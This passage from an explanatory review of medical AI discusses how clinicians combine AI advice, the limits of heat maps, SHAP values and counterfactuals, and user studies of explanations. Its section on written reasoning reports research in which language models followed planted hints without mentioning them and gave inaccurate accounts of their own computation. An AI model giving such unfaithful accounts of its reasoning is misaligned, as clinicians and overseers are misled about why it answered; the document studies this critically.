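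In a hypothetical example, a radiologist sees a hazy patch and puts the odds of pneumonia at 3 to 1, or 75%. The AI also flags pneumonia, which would multiply the odds by 4 for someone who hadn't seen the image. But the AI is responding largely to the same patch, so its flag should multiply her odds by only 1.5, giving 4.5 to 1, or 82%. If she treats the flag as an independent opinion, she multiplies by 4 and reaches 12 to 1, or 92%. If she also gives it half the weight she should, she multiplies by 2 and reaches 86%, so the two mistakes partly offset each other.

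Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that giving the AI's advice too little weight would not by itself make a radiologist's decisions worse, since she would still move in the right direction, only too little. But counting the same evidence twice can make her decisions worse. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore backfire if they keep double-counting.

### What changes as models improve

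The doctor in the first section's example caught 40% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrode 5% of its correct advice. If she keeps those habits while the AI improves, her overrides have the following effect on 10,000 yes-or-no decisions:

| AI accuracy | AI errors | Errors she catches | Correct advice she overrides | Net change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,000 | 800 | 400 | +400 |
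| 90% | 1,000 | 400 | 450 | −50 |
| 95% | 500 | 200 | 475 | −275 |
| 99% | 100 | 40 | 495 | −455 |

Once the AI's accuracy passes about 89%, the clinician would do better to follow it every time, even though her own skill has not declined. If the AI were 99% accurate, her overrides would improve on its results only if she were more than 99 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice.

A clinician using a more accurate AI could override it less often, but she would still have to notice its remaining errors. If she reads 50 radiographs a day, an AI that is 80% accurate gives her about ten errors a day to practise spotting, while one that is 99% accurate gives her about one every two days. Wu and colleagues warn that automation bias makes the errors of more capable systems harder to detect and more likely to reach patients. Even if this is true of each error, the total number reaching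 patients may still fall. In the table's first row, 1,600 decisions are wrong even after the clinician has checked the AI. With a 99% accurate AI, 100 would be wrong if nobody checked it, provided that it is that accurate for the patients in question.

Counting every error equally may also undervalue her checks. When the AI is 99% accurate, she catches 40 errors but makes 495 bad overrides. Her checks are still worthwhile if each error she catches would have done more than about 12 times as much harm as a bad override. A missed brain bleed could easily be that much worse than an unnecessary scan. Vaccaro's team similarly argues for keeping people involved where rare errors are very harmful, as long as those people reduce such errors.

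### Letting AI decide some cases alone

If clinicians combine AI advice with their own knowledge badly, a hospital could instead divide cases between clinicians and the AI. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to assign each case based on the AI's prediction, weighing diagnostic accuracy against the cost of radiologists' time. Most cases went either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see its prediction. Many more would have gone to a radiologist with AI if radiologists had combined the information correctly, so training them to do this better could weaken the argument for dividing cases.

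Vaccaro's 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This finding is exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The corresponding 2024 evidence came from only three experiments.

Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, object that automating routine cases leaves clinicians with only the hardest ones. They expect clinicians to become complacent and lose skills, while the AI remains unreliable on rare presentations. They did not measure this, but the concern about skills is plausible because radiologists learn to recognise abnormalities partly by seeing many normal images. *Beyond autonomy* similarly favours AI "teammates" over autonomous systems. That may be a good aim, but in the language-model trials above, clinicians working with AI did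 worse than the AI alone.

A more serious problem is that the division relies on the AI's confidence, so no clinician sees a case that the AI gets confidently wrong. A hospital could reduce this risk by sending radiologists a random sample of the cases the AI handles alone, without showing them its answers. This would help the hospital estimate how often the AI is wrong on such cases and keep radiologists in practice on ordinary images, but it would take some of the time that automation saves.

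## What do technical explanations show, and what can a clinician read from them?

When a clinician disagrees with an AI, she has to work out which is right, and developers often add an explanation to help her. Most explanations come from a second calculation that runs after the model produces its output. They are usually approximations, and a clinician can easily read more into one than the calculation supports.

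An explanation can look plausible to a doctor without being faithful to how the model works. Suppose a pneumonia model has learned to recognise the text marker that a portable scanner prints in the corner of its images, because the sickest patients tend to get portable X-rays. A heat map that highlighted the marker would be faithful but implausible, and a doctor who saw it would rightly distrust the model. A heat map that highlighted the lung would be plausible but unfaithful, and she might accept the model's advice. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) cites a study of models that detected Covid-19 from chest radiographs with high accuracy. Many of these models relied on text markers, image edges or the position of the patient's shoulders instead of signs of disease.

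### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the model's output. The simplest methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Others also use the model's internal activity or repeat the calculation many times, which takes longer, according to *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging*.

Grad-CAM, a widely used method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, works on convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through layers of filters. Each filter in the last of these layers produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responded to each part of the image. To explain a pneumonia score, Grad-CAM takes five steps:

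1. It calculates how much the score would rise if each number in each feature map rose slightly. These values are the gradients.
2. It averages the gradients across each feature map, which gives one weight per map.
3. It multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds the results together, cell by cell.
4. It replaces any negative total with zero.
5. It enlarges the grid to the size of the image and displays it as colour.

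Suppose a network has only two feature maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. If the filters' responses in one cell are 4 and 1, the total is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, and the cell gets colour. If the responses in another cell are 1 and 5, the total is −0.5, which becomes zero, and the cell stays clear.

An area without colour may therefore have had no effect on the score or may have lowered it. If the patient in the pneumonia case had an enlarged heart, this could have lowered the model's score for pneumonia, and the doctor would see no colour over the heart.

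The coloured region also looks more precise than it is. The networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe produce a grid of 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers about 2.5 cm of a chest radiograph 35 cm wide. The region's smooth edge comes from enlarging this grid and is not a reliable guide to the border of the consolidation. When software scales the colours separately for each image, as it commonly does, bright red marks the highest value in that image, not a high probability of disease.

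The doctor can conclude that the pneumonia score was sensitive to something in the coloured region, but the map does not show what. It could have been the texture of the haze, the edge of the diaphragm or a wire lying on the patient's chest. Even if it was the haze, the map would not help her much, because pneumonia and heart failure can both cause haze in the same place, and a map for "heart failure" might colour the same patch.

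### Do heat maps depend on the model?

A heat map that reflects what a model has learned should change when the model loses that learning. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working backwards. A second test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels but could only guess on new images. In the paper's medical comparison, an explanation that stayed the same after someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random could not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

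Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which produce sharper pictures, failed. Their maps barely changed however much of the network the researchers randomised. Some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. The values in the maps from integrated gradients, another common method, did change, but the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, so a person judging by eye could have missed the difference.

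Passing these tests shows that a map depends on the model, but not that it highlights the right region. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists at locating findings. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but all of them did worse than the radiologists, especially on findings that were small or had complex shapes. A map may miss a finding because the method misrepresents the model, or because the model used another part of the image. In the second case the map is accurate and the fault is in the model, so locating a finding poorly does not prove that a map is unfaithful.

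Later work has not removed these doubts. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* describes a benchmark in which the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the lesion only about 41% of the time. The review also found that Grad-CAM and similar methods remain the most common explanations in that field, often because developers can easily add them to an existing model.

*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* tested faithfulness more directly. The researchers kept only the parts of a chest X-ray that a map ranked as most important and measured how far the model's prediction score recovered as they kept more of the image. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, below the 0.683 for randomly chosen parts of the image, while a method called guided integrated gradients scored 0.735. Because the Grad-CAM maps had looked more focused, the researchers advised caution about the measure.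 The mismatch could equally be a reason for caution about the maps, since a focused appearance makes them plausible but not necessarily faithful. The test can't show whether the measure or the maps are at fault, because a model may also behave oddly when most of an image is missing.

### Lists of factors

For models that use measurements such as blood tests, explanation software often lists the factors that contributed most to the model's output. LIME, one common method, makes many altered copies of the patient's data, records the model's output for each and fits a simple formula to the results. Grote gives an invented example in which the LIME explanation for a high risk of kidney failure lists advanced age at 25%, high blood pressure at 20% and high creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function, at 15%.

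Another method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, which comes from the mathematics of cooperative games. There it divides a payoff among players according to what each one adds. In SHAP the players are the patient's measurements, and the payoff is the difference between her score and the average score. The Shapley value of factor *i* is:

φᵢ = sum over all *S* of [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

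Here *n* is the number of factors, *S* is any set of factors that excludes *i*, |*S*| is the number of factors in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when it has only the factors in *S*. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *i*. The Shapley value is therefore the change in the model's average output when factor *i* is added, averaged over every order in which the factors could be added.

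Suppose a model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from low blood pressure and a high blood level of lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen.

| Measurements available to the model | Predicted risk of sepsis |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Lactate only | 25% |
| Blood pressure only | 20% |
| Both | 45% |

If lactate comes first, it raises the risk from 10% to 25%, or 15 percentage points. If it comes second, it raises the risk from 20% to 45%, or 25 points. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 20 points. Blood pressure adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its value is 15. The two values add up to 35 points, which is the difference between the patient's risk of 45% and the average risk of 10%.

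The doctor would see a bar of +20 for lactate and one of +15 for blood pressure. She could not tell from the bars that 10 of the 35 points arose only because the two findings occurred together. The Shapley value splits those points equally between them.

The bars also depend on whom the software compares the patient with. Most models cannot run with a measurement missing, so SHAP fills in values from a reference group. If the developer used intensive care patients as the reference group, the four risks in the table might become 30%, 38%, 36% and 45%. Lactate's contribution would then fall from 20 points to 8.5, even though the patient, the model and her score were the same.

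A factor can contribute a lot to a model's score without causing the illness. Suppose the sepsis model also uses whether a doctor has ordered blood cultures, which are tests for bacteria. Doctors order them when they suspect sepsis, so the order could contribute a lot to the score. Cancelling it would lower the score without making the patient safer. Mattioli and Pelillo cite the view that a causal claim in medicine needs evidence of a mechanism as well as a statistical association, and a Shapley value doesn't provide evidence of a mechanism. They think a list of factors can be enough to communicate a risk, but not to justify a treatment.

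A clinician can use the list to check the inputs that mattered most. If lactate added 20 points and the blood sample stood for hours before analysis, which can raise the reading, she has good reason to repeat the test.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, several participants commented that the factors listed to explain the AI's recommendations did not seem to make physiological sense. In such cases, the model may have learned a coincidence in its training data or a real pattern that doctors do not know about, and a clinician cannot tell which from the list.

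### Similar cases and prototypes

Software can also show past cases that resemble the current one. An image model converts each radiograph into a list of numbers, and the software finds the earlier radiographs whose numbers are closest. The doctor might see five of them with their confirmed diagnoses. She can judge these radiographs by looking at them, which she can't do with a gradient.

A program that supports its diagnosis by showing a clinician five similar past cases may not measure similarity as she would. It may rate two radiographs as similar because they came from the same scanner or because the patients are the same size. The set of cases it searches also matters. If it searches only among patients with pneumonia, it will find five pneumonia cases for anyone, including a patient with heart failure. She would learn more from the five closest cases whatever their diagnosis, particularly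 if two of those patients had heart failure.

A prototype model learns a set of typical image parts during training and calculates its output from how closely a new image matches them. The comparison shown to the clinician is therefore part of the calculation rather than an approximation made afterwards. Grote discusses a similar mammography model by Barnett and colleagues (2021), which imitates how radiologists reason from earlier cases. A clinician may still think two patches match because of their shape when the model matched them on brightness.

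*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Several studies linked explanations that used examples or named clinical concepts to improvements in both clinicians' opinions of the AI and measured results. Heat maps and lists of factors more often improved only clinicians' opinions. The review describes this evidence as methodologically fragile.

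### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For the sepsis patient, it might read: "With a lactate of 1.6 instead of 4.0, the risk would be 18%, below the alert threshold of 20%." Anyone with access to the model can check this by entering the new value. The explanation is therefore faithful in the narrow sense that it is true of the model, although it may leave out most of what went into the score.

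An explanation may show that a lower lactate would have cancelled the alert. A doctor could misread this as advice to lower the lactate, but doing that without treating the infection would improve the score more than the patient's condition. Many different changes would usually cancel an alert, and the program shows only one or a few. Some are useless to a doctor, such as making the patient 30 years younger. With images, the program has to generate an altered picture, perhaps one without a hazy area, and it may also change other details.

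Mattioli and Pelillo argue that a clinician needs a counterfactual or an account of the mechanism to justify an intervention. That seems right if the counterfactual is about the patient, such as whether he would recover without antibiotics. Evidence for such a counterfactual comes from trials and physiology, not from rerunning the model.

Knowing how the model would respond can still be useful. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, cite a study in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. They regard this ability as a degree of causal understanding of the system. For instance, a doctor who knows that a sepsis alert depends heavily on lactate can be more sceptical of it in a patient who has just had a seizure, because seizures also raise lactate.

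### Written reasoning

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which makes their explanations the easiest to read and probably also to over-interpret. The written steps, or chain of thought, may guide the model to its answer, or they may accompany an answer it would have given anyway.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines written reasoning as faithful if it identifies all the factors that mattered to the answer and correctly describes how they led to it. It does not have to record every internal calculation. In one of the paper's examples, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found that it partly used memorised approximate sums. When they asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues also examined recent papers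 on models that use chain of thought. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, the central claims depended on the written steps reflecting the model's real computation.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, on 100 medical exam questions. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and quoted the part of the question that each step relied on. The researchers then blanked out these parts one at a time and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time, which suggests that most of the stated reasons were not individually necessary. But exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a doctor's answer would also often stay the same if one were removed. The researchers accept that removing single steps gives only a lower limit on how much the reasons mattered.

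Their test with hints is more worrying. When the researchers added a sentence saying that a wrong option was correct, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Explanations from ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude's mentioned it about half the time. A doctor's question can also contain a hint. If she writes that she suspects heart failure, the model may give that diagnosis and list reasons that leave out her suspicion. She could then mistake its reply for an independent opinion.

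Researchers disagree about how much such tests prove. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, though they consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous. An explanation that omits a hint is incomplete, but the reasons it gives may still have contributed to the answer.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' written reasoning changes when the facts of a case change. They made clinically important edits to medical questions, such as reversing a negation or changing the patient's age. In one question, they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness". Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, still reasoned about the acute form and chose the same drug. Across 11 models whose reasoning was available, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the edit in 72.9% of cases,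 with rates for individual models ranging from 26% to 96%.

Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the evidence of unfaithfulness is that the reasoning did not mention the new fact. In some cases that omission is reasonable, since a doctor would also leave out a patient's age if it made no difference. Xu and colleagues have stronger evidence from two other tests. Accuracy stayed about the same when they corrupted the written steps and when they asked the models to answer without any steps, so these models evidently did not need their written reasoning to answer these questions.

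All 11 models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the figures may not apply to the much larger models that clinicians can now use. The reasoning steps may also matter more in hard cases that a model cannot answer without working through them. Tests that edit the reasoning can also overstate its effect on the answer. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) warns that a medical model that handles both images and text may change its answer because it follows whatever text it receives. A researcher could mistake this for evidence that the model's own reasoning determines its answers.

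A clinician can still use written reasoning if she treats it as an argument and not as a record of how the model reached its answer. She can check its claims, such as whether the patient had a fever or whether the guideline recommends the drug. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* argues that a useful explanation should help distinguish the alternatives, show which evidence supports or weakens each, and show what information is missing. Text that does this can help her even if it misdescribes how the model reached its answer. The main danger is that a model can make a persuasive case for the wrong diagnosis from true statements alone, by selecting those that favor it.

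### Should validation come first?

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current explanations cannot justify decisions about individual patients. The methods are approximations that sometimes fail, and a clinician looking at one case cannot tell when. Even if a method works, she has to interpret the output herself. When a heat map highlights a hazy patch, she is likely to assume that the model responded to the haze because she would have.

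They would instead focus on validation, meaning thorough tests of a model's accuracy both where it was developed and elsewhere. They also caution against requiring explanations as a condition for using AI in clinics. They see a role for explanations in finding faults during development and audits. This fits their argument because an engineer can look for patterns across many cases. If 300 of 1,000 heat maps highlight a text marker, the model probably has a problem, even if some of the maps are wrong.

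Babic and colleagues go further, calling what clinicians gain from such explanations "ersatz understanding", as HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports. Cynthia Rudin, whom Hatherley and colleagues quote, argues that explanations added after the fact must be wrong, because a completely faithful one would be identical to the model and would make the model unnecessary. This seems too strong, because on the definition that Barez and colleagues use, an explanation can leave out most of a model's calculations and still be faithful if it gets the important causes right.

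Hatherley and colleagues reply that people also give explanations that do not match how they reached their judgments, and that medicine relies on those anyway. Scientists likewise learn from simplified models that are not literally true. Hatherley and colleagues also cite an experiment in which heat maps improved radiologists' accuracy, and suggest combining explanations of single outputs with information about how developers built and tested the system. The comparison with people shows that an inexact explanation can be useful. But the comparison is limited, because a doctor can question a colleague and has usually had years to learn when that colleague is wrong.

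*Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* argues that explanations also help show whether the clinician or the AI is wrong when they disagree, because the clinician can check whether the factors behind the output make medical sense. It concedes that this works mostly for systematic errors, such as a model's reliance on text markers, and that random errors are much harder to identify.

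A validated model can still fail at another hospital because the patients are different, the staff label data differently or the cameras are a different make. Ghassemi and colleagues, like Alex London, compare a well-tested AI with a well-tested drug, but Grote objects that results for AI do not carry over to new settings as well as the results of drug trials do. A hospital may therefore need to validate the model on its own patients, and again when conditions change.

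Grote prefers models designed to be interpretable over heat maps. One example is the mammography network that compares images with earlier cases. He doubts that very simple models are feasible for many medical tasks, but he thinks developers can combine neural networks with parts that clinicians understand. Mattioli and Pelillo add that some interpretable models have matched the accuracy of opaque ones, so hospitals do not always have to choose between accuracy and interpretability.

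The right standard may also depend on the decision. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a review of the ethical arguments, describes a view that explanations are more necessary when a decision has greater consequences. According to some of the works it covers, an unexplained system would be acceptable where patients have no good alternative, for instance in a region with few specialists.

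Ghassemi and colleagues make a strong case about accepting advice, because even a perfectly faithful explanation shows why a model produced an output, not that the output is correct. Their case is weaker when it comes to rejecting advice. If a list of factors draws a doctor's attention to a spoiled blood sample, she has a specific reason to override the alert for that patient. Validation could not have given her that reason, because it measures how often the model is right across many patients. But an explanation can expose only the errors that show up in it, and a heat map that covers the correct part of the lung does not rule out errors that the map doesn't show.

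## Do explanations help clinicians tell right advice from wrong?

To help a clinician tell right advice from wrong, an explanation has to raise her accuracy when the advice is right (*p*) or when it is wrong (*q*) without lowering the other. Researchers can test this only by showing clinicians some wrong advice, and several have done so deliberately.

### A fault in plain view

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether heat maps would help 457 clinicians recognise a badly biased model. The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The survey contained nine cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working well enough. Each case included the patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest radiograph. Participants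 judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) or some combination of these.

Participants assessed the first two cases without AI, with a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. In the next six cases, they saw AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions without them.

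One biased model rated anyone aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The model's heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. They accurately showed what the model used, but those features were not a plausible basis for diagnosing pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team thought the fault was obvious and had expected participants to notice it.

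| Change from baseline accuracy, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Predictions alone | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heat maps recovered only about 2.3 of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost to the biased model, and this difference was not statistically significant (−2.7 to 7.2). The data are therefore compatible with a moderate benefit but not with a full recovery. With the standard model, heat maps added 1.5 points, but the intervals overlap so much that this gain could be chance.

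Participants had the same kinds of information in these cases as in the baseline cases, so they could have kept their usual accuracy by ignoring the AI. Instead, the biased predictions led them to diagnose diseases that patients did not have. The Hospitalist reports that most of the drop in accuracy was in specificity, the share of people without a disease whom clinicians correctly clear.

These figures also roughly show how much bias would cancel the AI's benefit. Without heat maps, the gain of 2.9 points on ordinary predictions and the loss of 11.3 points on biased ones balance when about one prediction in five is biased. With heat maps, the gain and loss balance when about one in three is biased. Both estimates are uncertain because the gains and losses used to calculate them are uncertain.

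Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, which may explain why such obvious maps failed. Someone who doesn't know this might see colour over a collarbone as a badly drawn map rather than a sign that the model learned the wrong thing. The researchers suggested that clinicians may need practice with explanations, or that text might work better than images. The participants were not imaging specialists, and they were answering a web survey in which no patient could be harmed.

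### Faster agreement

A model as crudely biased as this one should be rare. More often, a model is right most of the time, and its explanation looks reasonable even when it is wrong. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the University of Maryland simulated this in 2022 with a fictional AI assistant called ChestAId. They recruited 220 American physicians, including 132 radiologists. The rest worked in internal or emergency medicine.

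Each physician read eight chest radiographs, each with a short patient history. After opening each image, they saw ChestAId's diagnosis and could accept, modify or reject it. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two. Some physicians saw boxes around the regions that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw a typical radiograph of the suggested disease, with a note that the AI had found the two images similar.

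Three radiologists drew the boxes and chose the comparison images to imitate a high-performing system. Because no model produced the explanations, they could be plausible but could not faithfully show a model's reasoning. Heat maps from real models are often blurrier and sometimes miss the abnormality, so physicians might respond to them differently.

| | Highlighted regions | Comparison image |
|---|---|---|
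| Accuracy when the advice was right (*p*) | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong (*q*) | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Joint accuracy with 75% right advice | 75.5% | 70.5% |

The last row applies the formula from the first section. For highlighted regions, the result is 0.75 × 92.8 + 0.25 × 23.6 = 75.5%. For the comparison image, it is 0.75 × 85.3 + 0.25 × 26.1 = 70.5%.

Physicians who saw highlighted regions scored five percentage points higher overall than those who saw comparison images, entirely because they did better when the advice was right. But a physician who accepted every suggestion without looking at the image would have scored 75%, which is almost exactly what the highlighting group scored and more than the comparison group did.

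The 2.5-point difference on wrong advice was not significant, and the experiment included too little wrong advice to measure it well. If each reading is treated as independent, the data are compatible with highlighting being anywhere from 11 points worse to 6 points better on wrong advice. Even if it were 11 points worse, highlighting would still give higher joint accuracy with any AI that is right more than about 60% of the time. The experiment can't show whether either explanation is better than none, because every physician saw one.

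The researchers also measured how quickly physicians agreed or disagreed with the advice. They called this "simple trust", although it measures behaviour rather than attitude, and described it as "reliance without verification", which here means adopting the diagnosis without first checking it against the image. Physicians agreed faster when they saw highlighted regions, whether the advice was right or wrong. They spent about 19 seconds on advice with highlighted regions and about 23 seconds on advice with a comparison image.

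Part of that difference may arise simply because a second radiograph takes longer to study than a box. Still, the faster agreement with wrong advice is a warning sign. The physicians rated the two kinds of explanation about equally useful, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the effect.

One of the eight cases resembles the invented case in the first section. The patient had pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs, often caused by heart failure), which ChestAId sometimes misdiagnosed as pneumonia. Only 4 of the 24 physicians who got this wrong advice with highlighting made the right diagnosis, and only 6 of the 30 who got it with a comparison image did. When the advice was right, 94% of physicians made the right diagnosis. Nobody recorded the physicians' diagnoses before they saw the advice, so some of those who were wrong might have been wrong without it.

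### Can doctors check written reasoning?

Written reasoning makes claims that a doctor can check against the image and her own knowledge, whereas a box only shows where to look. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether written reasoning helps. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published teaching cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

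One group of 24 worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answers, with any errors left in, in one of three formats. Of these, 24 saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, 30 saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and 23 saw step-by-step reasoning that ended in one diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The plain diagnosis added 5.0 points and the list 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. Accuracy was also 7.2 points higher with step-by-step reasoning than with the plain diagnosis, though the lower end of the confidence interval was close to zero (0.3 to 14.2).

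Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists judge when to follow the advice and when to override it. The ranges below come from their figures on how often radiologists followed GPT-4, which are separate for cases in which its explanation was correct and cases in which it was not.

| | Plain diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% (first on the list), 80% (anywhere on it) | 80% |
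| Radiologists followed a right diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often when it came with reasoning as when it was a plain diagnosis, which suggests that reading the reasoning didn't help them spot errors. Mistakes in the reasoning didn't appear to make them more wary either. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they followed it in 94.0% of cases with faulty reasoning and 90.8% of cases with sound reasoning. These figures come from few cases, which probably differed in difficulty.

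The radiologists who saw reasoning followed right advice more often, without following more wrong advice. That would be useful if the format caused it, but GPT-4 was also right more often in that format, on 16 of the 20 cases compared with 15 for the plain diagnosis. One extra right answer would raise a group's accuracy by 4.7 points if 94% of the radiologists followed it and all of them would otherwise have been wrong. The real contribution was probably smaller, but it could account for a good part of the 7.2 points.

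The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from the effect of better advice. They still found a benefit from step-by-step reasoning in a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. When they kept only the cases in which all formats were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. Accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with reasoning, 89.6% with the plain diagnosis and 95.8% with the list.

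This last analysis is weak evidence in either direction. The percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases, and such high accuracy suggests that GPT-4 was right in nearly all of them, so they could hardly show whether reasoning exposes errors. Spitzer and colleagues also point out that the restriction removes the cases in which AI support mattered most.

The small groups add to the doubt, since a few unusually good radiologists can raise the average of 23 people. When the researchers adjusted for experience and similar characteristics, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the plain diagnosis was no longer significant. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning was better than no AI, but much weaker evidence that the reasoning itself was the cause.

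The list of five diagnoses had a clearer effect on how radiologists handled errors. They usually followed its first entry, even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can seem complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. The seven cases where the first entry was wrong were not all the same as the cases where the other formats were wrong, which may explain some of the difference. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists.

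### More confidence than accuracy

Two studies of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, used explanations designed to suit their readers. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, trained a model to recognise features that dermatologists already look for, such as black dots near the edge of a mole. The model diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two of these features, so they are the basis of the diagnosis rather than an explanation guessed at afterwards. The clinician sees them named in words and outlined on the image.

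The 116 clinicians in the study diagnosed magnified images of melanomas and harmless moles, first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and explanation. The average of their accuracy on melanomas and their accuracy on moles rose from 66.2% without AI to 72.3% with the diagnosis. Adding the explanation raised it to 73.2%, which was not a significant improvement.

The explanation had larger effects on clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses, which rose by about 12%, and on their trust in the AI's decisions, which rose by about 18%. They also agreed with the AI slightly more often. When the AI was wrong, their agreement rose from 63% to 67.9%, a difference that could be chance (interval: 1.2 points lower to 10.9 points higher). Greater confidence doesn't help a patient if the diagnosis is no more accurate, and a doctor who feels sure that a melanoma is harmless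 may be less likely to remove it.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, did find that explanations improved accuracy. The study tracked the eye movements of dermatologists who each diagnosed 16 images. For the 76 dermatologists in the main comparison, accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with the explanation added. That gain averages less than half an additional correct diagnosis per dermatologist across the 16 images. Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

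The researchers suggest several reasons why this study found a significant effect and the earlier one did not. The newer model was more accurate. It showed only the explanation it was most confident about, whereas the earlier model showed all of them, including doubtful ones. The dermatologists also only had to diagnose each image, without rating their confidence and trust each time.

The order of the phases may be another reason. Everyone first saw the images without explanations and then, at least two weeks later, saw the same images with them. The researchers cite evidence that dermatologists remember such images poorly, but practice or a second look could still have helped. A study in which half the participants saw the explanations first could have separated the effect of order from the effect of the explanations.

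Eye tracking showed that dermatologists looked more when they disagreed with the AI. When they saw only the AI's diagnosis, their eyes stopped on the screen about 14 times per image if they agreed with it and 20 times if they disagreed. When they also saw explanations, the figures were about 17 and 23. So they did not simply ignore the conflict, but eye movements can't show whether they were checking the AI's reasons or struggling with a difficult image. Looking more also does not always lead to the right answer.

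### Does the content of an explanation matter?

An explanation could affect clinicians regardless of its content. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) checked for this with a placebo explanation. In the study, 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for invented patients. Twelve of the 17 scenarios included a simulated AI recommendation, and a third of these were wrong.

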